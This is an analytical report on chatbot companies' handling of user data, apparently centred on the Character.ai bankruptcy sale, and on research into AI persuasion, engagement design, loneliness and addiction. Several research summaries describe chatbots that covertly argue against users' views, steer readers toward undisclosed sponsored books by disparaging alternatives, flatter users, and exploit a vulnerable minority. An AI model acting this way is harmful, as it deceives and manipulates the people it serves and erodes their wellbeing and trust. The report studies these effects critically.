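Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement from 2 December, values the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won its licence for $20 million.

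The company denies selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving with the app so that people can keep their accounts, characters and histories. This is a fair point, because users attached to a character would lose a great deal if the buyer received the app without their chats.

But the point applies only to people who still use the app. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the company's records showed more than 21.6 million accounts in the United States, while the Justice Department filing gives 12 million monthly users worldwide, so millions of the American accounts must be inactive. Their owners gain nothing from the transfer, and the company could have included their chats only if they asked to come back.

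The company also said it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or data to the buyer. This is a substantial concession, as about 2.1 million of the American accounts were registered to minors, and it would leave roughly 19.5 million in the sale. It may still fall short of what the states wanted, because they had objected to the sale of chats that people wrote as minors. Someone who was 16 in 2024 is now an adult, and children who gave a false age when they signed up would also count as adults in the company's records.

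The cash price is about $1.27 for each of those 19.5 million accounts, and it also covers the app, the brand and the AI models. The bidders therefore seem to have placed very little value on any one person's chats, however much their exposure could harm that person.

The sale was not final as of 5 December 2026. Judge Brendan Shannon was due to hear the case on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month. The court had also appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who must report on the privacy risks before any assets are transferred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The judge could approve the sale, attach conditions or block the transfer of data. If he set conditions that Smirks and Pangs rejected, the sale might fall through, but Immersive Holdings was the backup bidder.

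### Do companies build psychological profiles of users?

Public evidence indicates that chatbot companies store a great deal of revealing material about their users and make some inferences from it. It does not support the stronger claim, often made by critics, that the companies build detailed psychological profiles.

Some companies draw inferences about users from their chats and account activity. Meta infers interests from chats to choose advertisements. OpenAI has described estimating whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day when the account is active. Character.AI's risk scores would probably count as profiling under the GDPR, even though the company presumably used them for safety.

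In the most detailed example, the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT in May 2025 to print the hidden text it had received about him (*I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*). The text contained notes on the kind of replies he preferred, the topics he had discussed and how he used the product, including the average length of his messages. Some notes included a confidence level. A model's account of its own input can be wrong, but the amount of detail makes a complete fabrication unlikely. OpenAI may have changed the system since.

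None of this includes a Big Five score or a list of a user's emotional weak points, but a chatbot that can read Grace's old messages can still infer that she worries about her manager.

A company could also create such profiles later. Anyone who holds an archive of chats can use a language model to estimate users' personality scores, with the modest accuracy described earlier. As models improve, the holder will be able to infer more from the same archive, even if the user has stopped chatting. Nothing in the signed Character.AI contract would have stopped the buyer from doing this, though there is no evidence that it plans to.

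Outsiders cannot check most of what companies do internally. They cannot see which signals an advertising system uses, and an embedding of someone's chats is a list of numbers with no label showing that it captures loneliness. Even in the Character.AI case, the states complained that bidders had received information about the company's safety failures that the court and users had not. The risk scores drew public attention only because a bankrupt company had to sell its records, so other chatbot companies may well keep similar scores unknown to outsiders.

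## Does a psychological profile make a chatbot more persuasive?

The fear about psychological profiles is usually that a company will infer a user's traits, tailor a message to those traits, and so change what the user does. Each step can fail. If the inference is wrong, the message is tailored to traits the user doesn't have. If a tailored message works no better than a good general one, the profile adds nothing. And people may like a message without acting on it.

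Errors in the first step also limit what the other two can achieve. Suppose a company has two versions of an offer, one for extraverts and one for introverts. People accept the version that suits them 12% of the time and the other version 8% of the time. Choosing versions at random would get 10% acceptance, and choosing with perfect knowledge of everyone's personality would get 12%. If inferred and real extraversion had a correlation of 0.3, the company would correctly place about 60% of people in the more or less extraverted half. Acceptance would then be 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 8% = 10.4%, a fifth of the possible gain over choosing at random. A single general offer that 11% of people accepted would do better than this targeting.

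### Advertisements matched to personality

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested the full process of psychological targeting in three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by what people had liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database of likes and personality scores from the same people, so they could identify likes typical of extraverts ("Making People Laugh") or introverts ("Stargate").

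The first campaign, for a beauty retailer, had some advertisements written for extraverted women and others for introverted women, and showed both kinds to both audiences. The second, for a crossword app, did the same with people high and low in openness. The third was for a puzzle game whose existing audience was fairly introverted, so it compared the company's usual advertisement with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day.

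| Campaign | People reached | Outcome | Matching advertisement, per 100,000 people | Other advertisement, per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | 3,129,993 | Purchases | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | 84,176 | Installs | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | 534,250 | Installs | 374 | 324 |

The paper's best-known result, a rise of about 50% in purchases, comes from the beauty campaign. That is five more purchases per 100,000 people, based on only 390 purchases. Matching had no effect on clicks in that campaign. In the crossword campaign, matching had a clear benefit only for people low in openness. People high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the advertisement meant for the other group, though this could be due to chance.

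The researchers considered their estimates conservative because they judged each person by a single like. But they had also picked the likes with the most extreme average scores, whereas a company targeting everyone would have to include many people who are neither very extraverted nor very introverted.

A more serious objection is that Facebook's software shows each advertisement to the people in an audience who are most likely to respond, rather than to a random selection. If it happened to find keener shoppers for the matching advertisements, purchases would rise even if matching persuaded nobody. Eckles and colleagues raised this problem soon after publication. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agreed that such algorithms could threaten field studies in general but thought it highly unlikely that the algorithms explained these results.

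Both audiences saw both kinds of advertisement for the beauty retailer and the crossword app, so the results cannot be explained simply by one advertisement being better or one audience being keener to buy. However, an algorithm could still have found more receptive people when the advertisement matched the audience.

Later work suggests that the problem is common. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that even the platforms' own experiment tools send different advertisements to different mixes of users. Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, measured this in a live Meta campaign by adding a third group to the usual two. For this group, they gave the algorithm text aimed at women but showed users the original advertisement. Women's share of the views rose by 2.07 percentage points. Showing users the text as well lowered the share by 0.68 points.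 An ordinary A/B test would have found only the net rise of 1.39 points and would not have revealed that the algorithm caused it. The experiment measured who saw an advertisement, not who bought anything, so it cannot show how much of the 2017 effect was due to personality.

The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica made this kind of targeting notorious. It obtained data on millions of Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge, and advertised that it could target voters by personality. Nobody has shown that its profiles changed votes. Matz and colleagues mentioned media reports that a 2016 presidential campaign had used psychological profiles to discourage people from voting, but said it was uncertain whether the reports were true.

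### Messages written by language models

In 2017, people still had to write a separate advertisement for each personality. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3 to write the messages, with instructions as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". Across seven studies with 1,788 people, they ran 33 tests of whether people responded better to messages that matched their personality, morals or politics. The effect was in the expected direction in 30 tests and statistically significant in 20.

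Many of these tests compared a matching message with one written for a different kind of person, so they cannot show whether the match attracted people or the mismatch put them off. The last study is more useful because it compared tailored advertisements with general ones. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers, tailored to the most extreme trait of each of 297 people. Those who first saw a tailored Rome advertisement said they would spend $117 more on the trip than those who first saw a general one. Comparing each person's answers to both versions gave a difference of $58. The study found no clear effect for the trainers.

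None of these studies measured actual purchases. In a preregistered study where each person saw only one message on each topic, matching messages to people's traits improved ratings but did not significantly change how much people said they would pay. The researchers also measured traits with questionnaires, so they did not test the uncertain first step of inferring them.

Research on political advertisements has a similar weakness. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, four British samples of 440 to 804 people rated how persuasive advertisements seemed, which does not show that the advertisements changed their minds. People tend to rate political advertisements that match their openness as more persuasive, and a follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found that warnings did not remove this preference. In the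 ChatGPT research, telling people that an AI had written the messages for particular personalities made no significant difference either.

### Arguments in conversation

A chatbot can answer objections, which an advertisement cannot. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated online against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age, gender, education and political leaning. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people moved towards its position were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human without them. If a human opponent had a 50% chance of moving someone, GPT-4's chance would be 64%.

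Other researchers sometimes misread this figure as the effect of personalisation alone, as *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) does. But the comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds the personal facts. If GPT-4 was already the better debater, the figure overstates what the facts contributed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models set up to persuade them. The researchers personalised some conversations by giving the model the user's opinion and the reasons for it, by training models on conversations labelled with users' opinions and demographics, or by choosing replies with a reward model that used the same information.

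Personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three personalisation methods added more than one point. By comparison, telling a model to be as persuasive as it could moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.60.

Training also mattered more. For two open models, the researchers used the same technique as Chai, except that the reward model picked the draft, out of at least 12, that was predicted to change the user's mind most. This added 2.32 points.

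The most persuasive conversations contained the most factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so two extra claims were associated with a larger gain than giving the model information about the user. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later found that the same information-heavy approach was more persuasive than human experts.

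These models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of personal information. A small average effect can also include a large effect on a few people. If personalisation moved 2% of people by 20 points and no one else, the average would be 0.4 points, very close to the measured 0.43. The experiments do not show that this happened, but it is worth looking for because a chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to exploit a minority of that size.

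### Why the results seem to conflict

The findings conflict partly because studies compare tailored messages with different things. A tailored message can persuade better than one written for the wrong person, or than a human debater, and still do little better than a good general message. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, but it is of limited help here because it compared language models with humans, not personalised models with general ones.

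Another pitfall is to look only at personalised conversations and check which tactics correlated with success. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes how this happened to Lin and colleagues. After their first three experiments on political persuasion, personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, they included a control group that received no personalised answers and found no significant difference.

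The kind of information may also matter. Teeny and Matz, cited by Yazan and colleagues, argue that tailoring to someone's age or job should not help if the person attaches little importance to it. They expect personality and moral values to work better. This would explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found so little effect while the ChatGPT advertisements did fairly well. However, the advertising studies also measured something easier to change, people's opinions of an advertisement rather than their politics. A fair test would give one chatbot a person's demographics and another a personality profile, then have both argue for the same thing.

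Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring can backfire. In their experiment, 407 people decided whether an imaginary city should approve a flood-defence budget that experts had recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts. For some participants, it explained its arguments through their work, studies or hobbies, with phrases such as "Let me explain it based on your background in" the relevant field. The untailored, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts most. Tailoring or a warm tone alone made the assistant less persuasive, but combining them removed the disadvantage. Neither tailoring nor tone detectably changed what people decided. The assistant's phrasing was clumsy, and a subtler version might not have put people off.

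A user's mood during the conversation might be more useful for persuasion than demographics or personality. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people in virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. They moved towards its position in 53% of conversations when it had these signals and in 26% when it did not. The difference is large, but the sample was tiny. When the chatbot had the signals, it also had extra instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone, and it asked fewer questions. Those instructions may have caused some of the difference, and the heart rate may have added little.

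### Does memory make a difference?

Most of these experiments involved one conversation or one advertisement, whereas people may use the same chatbot for years. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) studied 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot was given summaries of the earlier sessions. For another, it was given a description of each person based on a long questionnaire about personality, life events and habits. For a third, it was given no information about them.

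People in both personalised groups noticed the difference, but they felt no closer to the chatbot than the third group did. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups, so it seems to have come from repeated use. At the end, participants asked the chatbot for unusual uses of a household object. The personalised groups did not accept more of its impossible suggestions, but the group with memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions on average. This effect was small (d = 0.17) and came from an exploratory analysis, so it may not hold up.

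Personalisation made people less willing to take advice after the first session, though this effect later shrank in the questionnaire group. It also appeared in the memory group, even though that group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The chatbot had already received instructions on how to personalise its replies, which may have made them sound presumptuous.

Memory could still help a company learn more about its users. The amount of personal information in people's messages rose faster in the memory group, although this result was also exploratory. Akbulut and colleagues summarise an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a chatbot with access to past conversations was no more appealing, but people were more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

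Five days is much shorter than the months a regular user spends talking to a chatbot. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a longer experiment with 3,160 American voters. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, and everyone spent four weeks getting used to the new one. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally.

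This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single open argument with the chatbot on the same subject at the end, which shifted their opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had too few opportunities to raise the subject. After five weeks, only a third of the first group had had a conversation in which it mentioned a basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% still never encountered the subject.

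The experiment does not measure the value of a profile, because Velez and colleagues did not randomly vary what the chatbot knew about people. It does show that a company also needs an occasion to use what it knows. Few people discuss a basic income with a chatbot, but many ask what to buy, and the end of every session is an opportunity to persuade the user to stay.

### Purchases and continued use

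Commercial persuasion probably matters more to a chatbot company than political persuasion. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored without telling the readers. When an ordinary search page put the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. The figure was 26.8% when a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade readers to choose them.

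Fewer than one in four readers in the last group reported noticing any bias. With a "Sponsored" label and a warning, the share choosing sponsored books fell only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI has promised that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers, which would rule out this kind of selling.

The chatbot often personalised its pitch, far more for sponsored books than for others. Greater use of this tactic was associated with an 11.8-point higher chance of success. Casting doubt on the other books had a stronger association (20.9 points), as did describing them flatly (18.9). These figures have the same weakness as Lin and colleagues' early results, because the chatbot chose its tactics. A reader who chatted happily about favourite novels may have given it more to personalise with and also been easier to persuade. The experiment therefore shows that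 a chatbot can sell books, but not that a psychological profile helps it do so.

The sponsored books were chosen at random, and Salvi and colleagues think an advertiser who matched products to people's preferences could do even better. This seems likely, but it would partly be ordinary good service, since a reader who loves detective stories may be glad to hear about a new one. Recommending it requires a record of her tastes but no judgement about whether she is neurotic.

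There is less evidence on whether profiling keeps people using a chatbot. In the farewell experiments, generic hooks were enough to keep people chatting. None of the trials described here compared a generic hook with one based on what a user had confided. Mentioning a user's break-up might keep them chatting much longer than "one more thing" would, or it might alarm them enough that they delete the app.

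### An experiment that would settle the question

A good test would recruit long-term users of a real chatbot and vary only what it knew about them. Volunteers would agree in advance to take part without knowing when the test would happen. The company would then randomly assign them to versions of the same model with the same aim, such as selling a product or bringing people back the next day. Each version would receive one of the following:

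- no information about the user
- the user's age, gender and other basic facts
- a personality profile inferred from the user's past conversations
- a personality profile inferred from a stranger's conversations

The stranger's profile is the most important control. It would come with the same instructions to personalise, so any advantage of the real profile would have to come from accurate knowledge of the user. If both profiles worked equally well, any benefit would come from the chatbot seeming to know the user. Both profiles would have to describe traits and leave out biographical facts, because users would notice details that belonged to someone else.

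The researchers should record what people buy and keep, whether they still use the chatbot a month later, and whether they are glad of it. They would need about 15,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the purchase rate from 10% to 11%. Only about 300 people in each group would belong to a vulnerable minority of 2%, so measuring the effect on them would take a much larger experiment. University researchers would struggle to recruit that many long-term users, but Chai has already run tests on a similar scale, and the largest chatbot companies could run the experiment on a small fraction of their users.

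## Does engagement-driven chatbot use harm people?

The charge that chatbots harm people by keeping them engaged combines four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What can test it |
|---|---|
| People use chatbots heavily | Usage records and surveys |
| Heavy users are worse off than light users | Surveys that measure both use and wellbeing, preferably several times |
| Chatbot use makes people worse off | An experiment that randomly assigns some people to stop or cut down |
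| Engagement-seeking design makes people worse off | An experiment that randomly assigns people to different versions of a chatbot |

A survey can't establish the last two claims, because loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot for hours. Personality can also distort a survey's results. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of active companion-app users, found that more neurotic people were much lonelier, but that session length had no significant direct link with loneliness.

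### How many people use chatbots for company

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general assistants such as ChatGPT for this, and few used companion apps.

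In OpenAI's records, a small group of users appears to account for much of the emotional use of ChatGPT. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. It then examined about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never. The signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and for a few people in over half of their conversations.

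The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, though heavy users were slightly more likely to. Most heavy users' conversations did not become more emotional over time, but a small group's did. The researchers could not tell from the records whether ChatGPT or events in these people's lives had caused the change.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In a parallel study, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the trial. Each person got one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) and one of three tasks (discussing a personal topic, an impersonal topic or anything they liked),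 which made nine groups of about 109 people.

On average, participants ended the trial slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

The result that attracted most attention was that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. The coefficients were small, at 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence.

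The link between talking to the chatbot for longer and being lonelier is only a correlation, although it comes from a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot version and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week would probably talk for longer and be lonelier in the fourth week. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would not remove that effect.

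At the same level of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people with text, though these advantages faded among those who talked longest. This comparison is not fully randomised either, because people spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. People with equal usage had therefore reacted differently to what they were given.

Another limit of the trial is that participants used the chatbot very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day with a maximum of under 28. Character.AI's users averaged 75 minutes a day, so the trial provides very little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion chatbot.

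### What happens over a year

Surveys that follow the same people for longer can help show which change comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, surveying them four times over a year. People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased this use went on to feel more emotionally isolated. However, the isolation finding rests on a single survey question, and chatbot use did not predict a fall in a broader measure of social connection. The researchers call their analyses exploratory.

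*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. A quarter of this second group had stopped using chatbots. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were intensive users at the second survey reported lower wellbeing and less time with others in person. But use at the start did not directly predict later wellbeing.

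The researchers suggest that chatbot use replaces time with other people. But they measured that time only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing. They would have seen the same figures if people had begun spending less time with others for some other reason and then turned to chatbots. The results are also less certain because 63% of participants dropped out, although most of those had left the recruitment site.

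### What happens when people stop

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans to give up chatbots, randomly assigning them to stop for either two weeks or one day. The participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. That would move a typical person from the middle of the group past about 4% of the others. The two-week group also met people face to face more often. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general wellbeing did not clearly change.

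Because participants were randomly assigned to their groups, this study gives better evidence than any survey does that chatbot use itself can make people lonelier, but the evidence is still not very firm. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, and the researchers had to make assumptions about the missing answers. Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has just gone without AI for two weeks may be inclined to notice benefits.

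The result doesn't fit well with the usual explanation that chatbots harm people because they are designed to prolong conversations. Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company, and those who spent more time on it each day did not benefit more from stopping, though those who had had accounts for longer did. Some reported asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. A chatbot may therefore make people a little lonelier just by being useful, even if it wasn't designed to keep them talking.

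### How a chatbot can comfort people and still leave them lonelier

Other experiments find that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024), people who talked to an AI companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also fell in the control group, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring, so the chatbot explains only part of the improvement. On most days, though, people who had just used it were less lonely than the control group.

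According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the same research found that an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The companion seems to have helped mainly because people felt heard.

Talking to a human may reduce loneliness more than talking to a chatbot over a longer period. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment by Li, Folk and colleagues in which university students interacted with a random fellow student, interacted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote a journal. Loneliness fell most among those paired with a fellow student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. The students in the human group had first met their partners briefly in person, which may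 have given them an advantage.

Some benefits don't depend on chatbots replacing human contact. In another experiment that the Association for Psychological Science describes, people who used AI to practise a difficult conversation were more likely to then have it with the person concerned. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial, users of Flourish became calmer and avoided a decline in wellbeing seen in the control group, though both effects were tiny (standardised coefficients of 0.04). Flourish used no farewell hooks in the audit, so a companion can do people some good without them.

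A chatbot can provide short-term relief and still cause long-term harm. Suppose Henry rates his loneliness at 6 out of 10 most evenings, and an hour with a companion app lowers it to 4 until the next day. He starts skipping his weekly football game to chat, and his usual rating rises by 0.1 a week. Ten weeks later, he starts each evening at 7 and the app brings him down to 5.

A study of any one evening would find that the app reduces Henry's loneliness by two points, while a study comparing him with a similar man who kept playing football would find that Henry had become a point lonelier. Both findings would be correct, and because he is lonelier, Henry now has more reason to open the app than he did at the start. If he chatted only on evenings when he would otherwise have been alone, he would get the relief without becoming lonelier overall.

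### Does the design make a difference?

After their survey, Kirk and colleagues tested the effects of chatbot design in a four-week trial with the same 2,028 people. They identified a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted it in different amounts to make five versions of one chatbot. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm, and the warmest claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

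Participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first, by 11 points out of 100, but the difference shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Attachment to these versions did not fade in the same way. People who used them were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship than people who used the colder versions, by about 6 points on each measure. The moderately warm version had the strongest effects, while the warmest put some people off.

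Relationship-seeking design made people more attached to the chatbot but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after four weeks. The confidence intervals make an average effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics.

A minority may still have fared badly. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants increasingly disliked parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less, a possible sign of dependence. However, 25% would have shown this pattern if both feelings had risen or fallen at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. Roughly 25% of people who got a relationship-seeking version showed the pattern, compared with 21% of those who got a colder one. That is one extra case for every 23 people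 who got the relationship-seeking version, or one for every 11 if they also talked about emotional matters.

The evidence that flattery harms people is stronger. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. By the end of one three-week study, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Given a choice, most participants preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood.

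Training on users' approval can make a chatbot sycophantic, so these trials are probably the closest research has come to connecting engagement training with harm. But flattery can have other causes, and none of the trials compared a chatbot trained for engagement with the same chatbot without that training. Chai made that comparison in its 2023 tests but did not measure wellbeing.

### Is heavy use an addiction?

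*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums, written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, in which people described their own chatbot use as addictive. It identified three types of addiction.

| Type | What the person keeps doing | Entries | What seems to sustain it |
|---|---|---|---|
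| Escapist roleplay | Living in stories and worlds created with a chatbot | 125 | Escape from problems, access to favourite characters |
| Pseudosocial companion | Treating a chatbot as a partner, friend or relative | 86 | Loneliness, constant agreement |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | Asking one question after another | 13 | Instant answers to anything |

The remaining 110 entries had no clear type. Roleplay was the most common of the three types, although much of the research on dependence is about companionship. Shen and colleagues trace all three to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

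The types may call for different remedies. Of 19 entries about replacing chatbots with hobbies or similar activities, such as writing stories, 18 reported that it helped. This seemed to work best for roleplay. Making real connections helped in all four companion cases but in none of the three roleplay cases. Just trying to break the habit helped 13 people and failed for 15. These numbers are too small to guide treatment.

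Self-reports like these can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so people who use chatbots happily for hours would not appear in the sample. No clinician examined the writers, and nobody checked their stories. The coders also took most of their symptom list from existing theories of addiction, which partly explains why the results resemble addiction.

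#### The clinical dispute

Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists chatbot addiction, so researchers borrow from gaming. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises gaming disorder, which has three features, usually lasting 12 months:

- the person has lost control over gaming
- gaming increasingly takes priority over other interests and daily activities
- the person continues despite negative consequences

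The American manual, DSM-5, lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, including withdrawal, deceiving others about use and loss of interest in other activities. A person must meet at least five within 12 months. Time spent is not enough on its own under either manual. A retired woman who writes detective stories with a chatbot for three hours every evening and still sees her friends would show none of the ICD-11 features. A student who spends the same three hours might show all of them if he keeps trying to quit, has dropped his other interests and is failing his course.

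In a 2025 paper whose title says that people are not becoming "AIholic", Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux question whether chatbot addiction is a valid idea. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, the objection is that there is too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. Calling ordinary enthusiasm an illness could stigmatise people and send them for treatment they don't need, but refusing to recognise a real disorder could leave people without help.

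The Reddit entries answer part of the objection, since some people evidently do have a serious problem. In 63 of the 334 entries, people described chatbots interfering with work, study or other parts of their lives, and in 45 they had tried to cut down and failed. But the entries do not establish that the problem lasted a year, or that the chatbot caused it rather than something else, such as depression. Shen and colleagues also did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing ever more time to get the same effect. Instead, some users opened more conversations or relied on chatbots for more kinds of task. "Problematic use" seems a safer description until clinicians have assessed such users and followed them over time.

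### Who is most at risk?

Zhang and colleagues cite a nationally representative 2025 survey of American teenagers in which roughly three-quarters had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% used companions for emotional or mental health support.

There is much less evidence about how engagement-driven chatbot use affects teenagers. The British trial recruited adults, and participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial were 40 on average. In the latter, older people became slightly more dependent on the chatbot, though this finding was exploratory. Concern about teenagers rests mainly on how many of them use companion chatbots and on what is known about adolescence, rather than on trials.

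The evidence about isolated people is somewhat better. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who form strong attachments to others were more likely to end up lonely, and those who had used companion apps before were more likely to become dependent. These are all correlations. Elizabeth Dunn, who worked on the year-long loneliness study, says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

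Among people with mental health problems, it is especially hard to tell whether chatbot use is a cause or a result of their distress. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Reddit posts by Replika users contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than posts by comparison groups. But many of the 18 companion users interviewed said they had started during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship, when their distress might have grown anyway. In the addiction study, 22 entries about roleplay mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasising so much that it disrupts daily life. Some of these writers had the problem before they used chatbots and said that chatbots made it worse.

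### How rare are severe outcomes?

Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of young users, but individual cases cannot show how often such deaths happen, and the trials are too small to measure the rate. Even if none of 981 people had a severe outcome in a month, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% (the rough upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of people). Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be more than 3 million people.

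In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, those rates correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates count signs in conversations rather than diagnoses or deaths, and they do not show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, helped or not affected.

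## How does European law treat manipulative and addictive design?

The European Union (EU) has no law specifically about companion apps. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, point out that such apps may still fall under the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the GDPR. General consumer law also applies.

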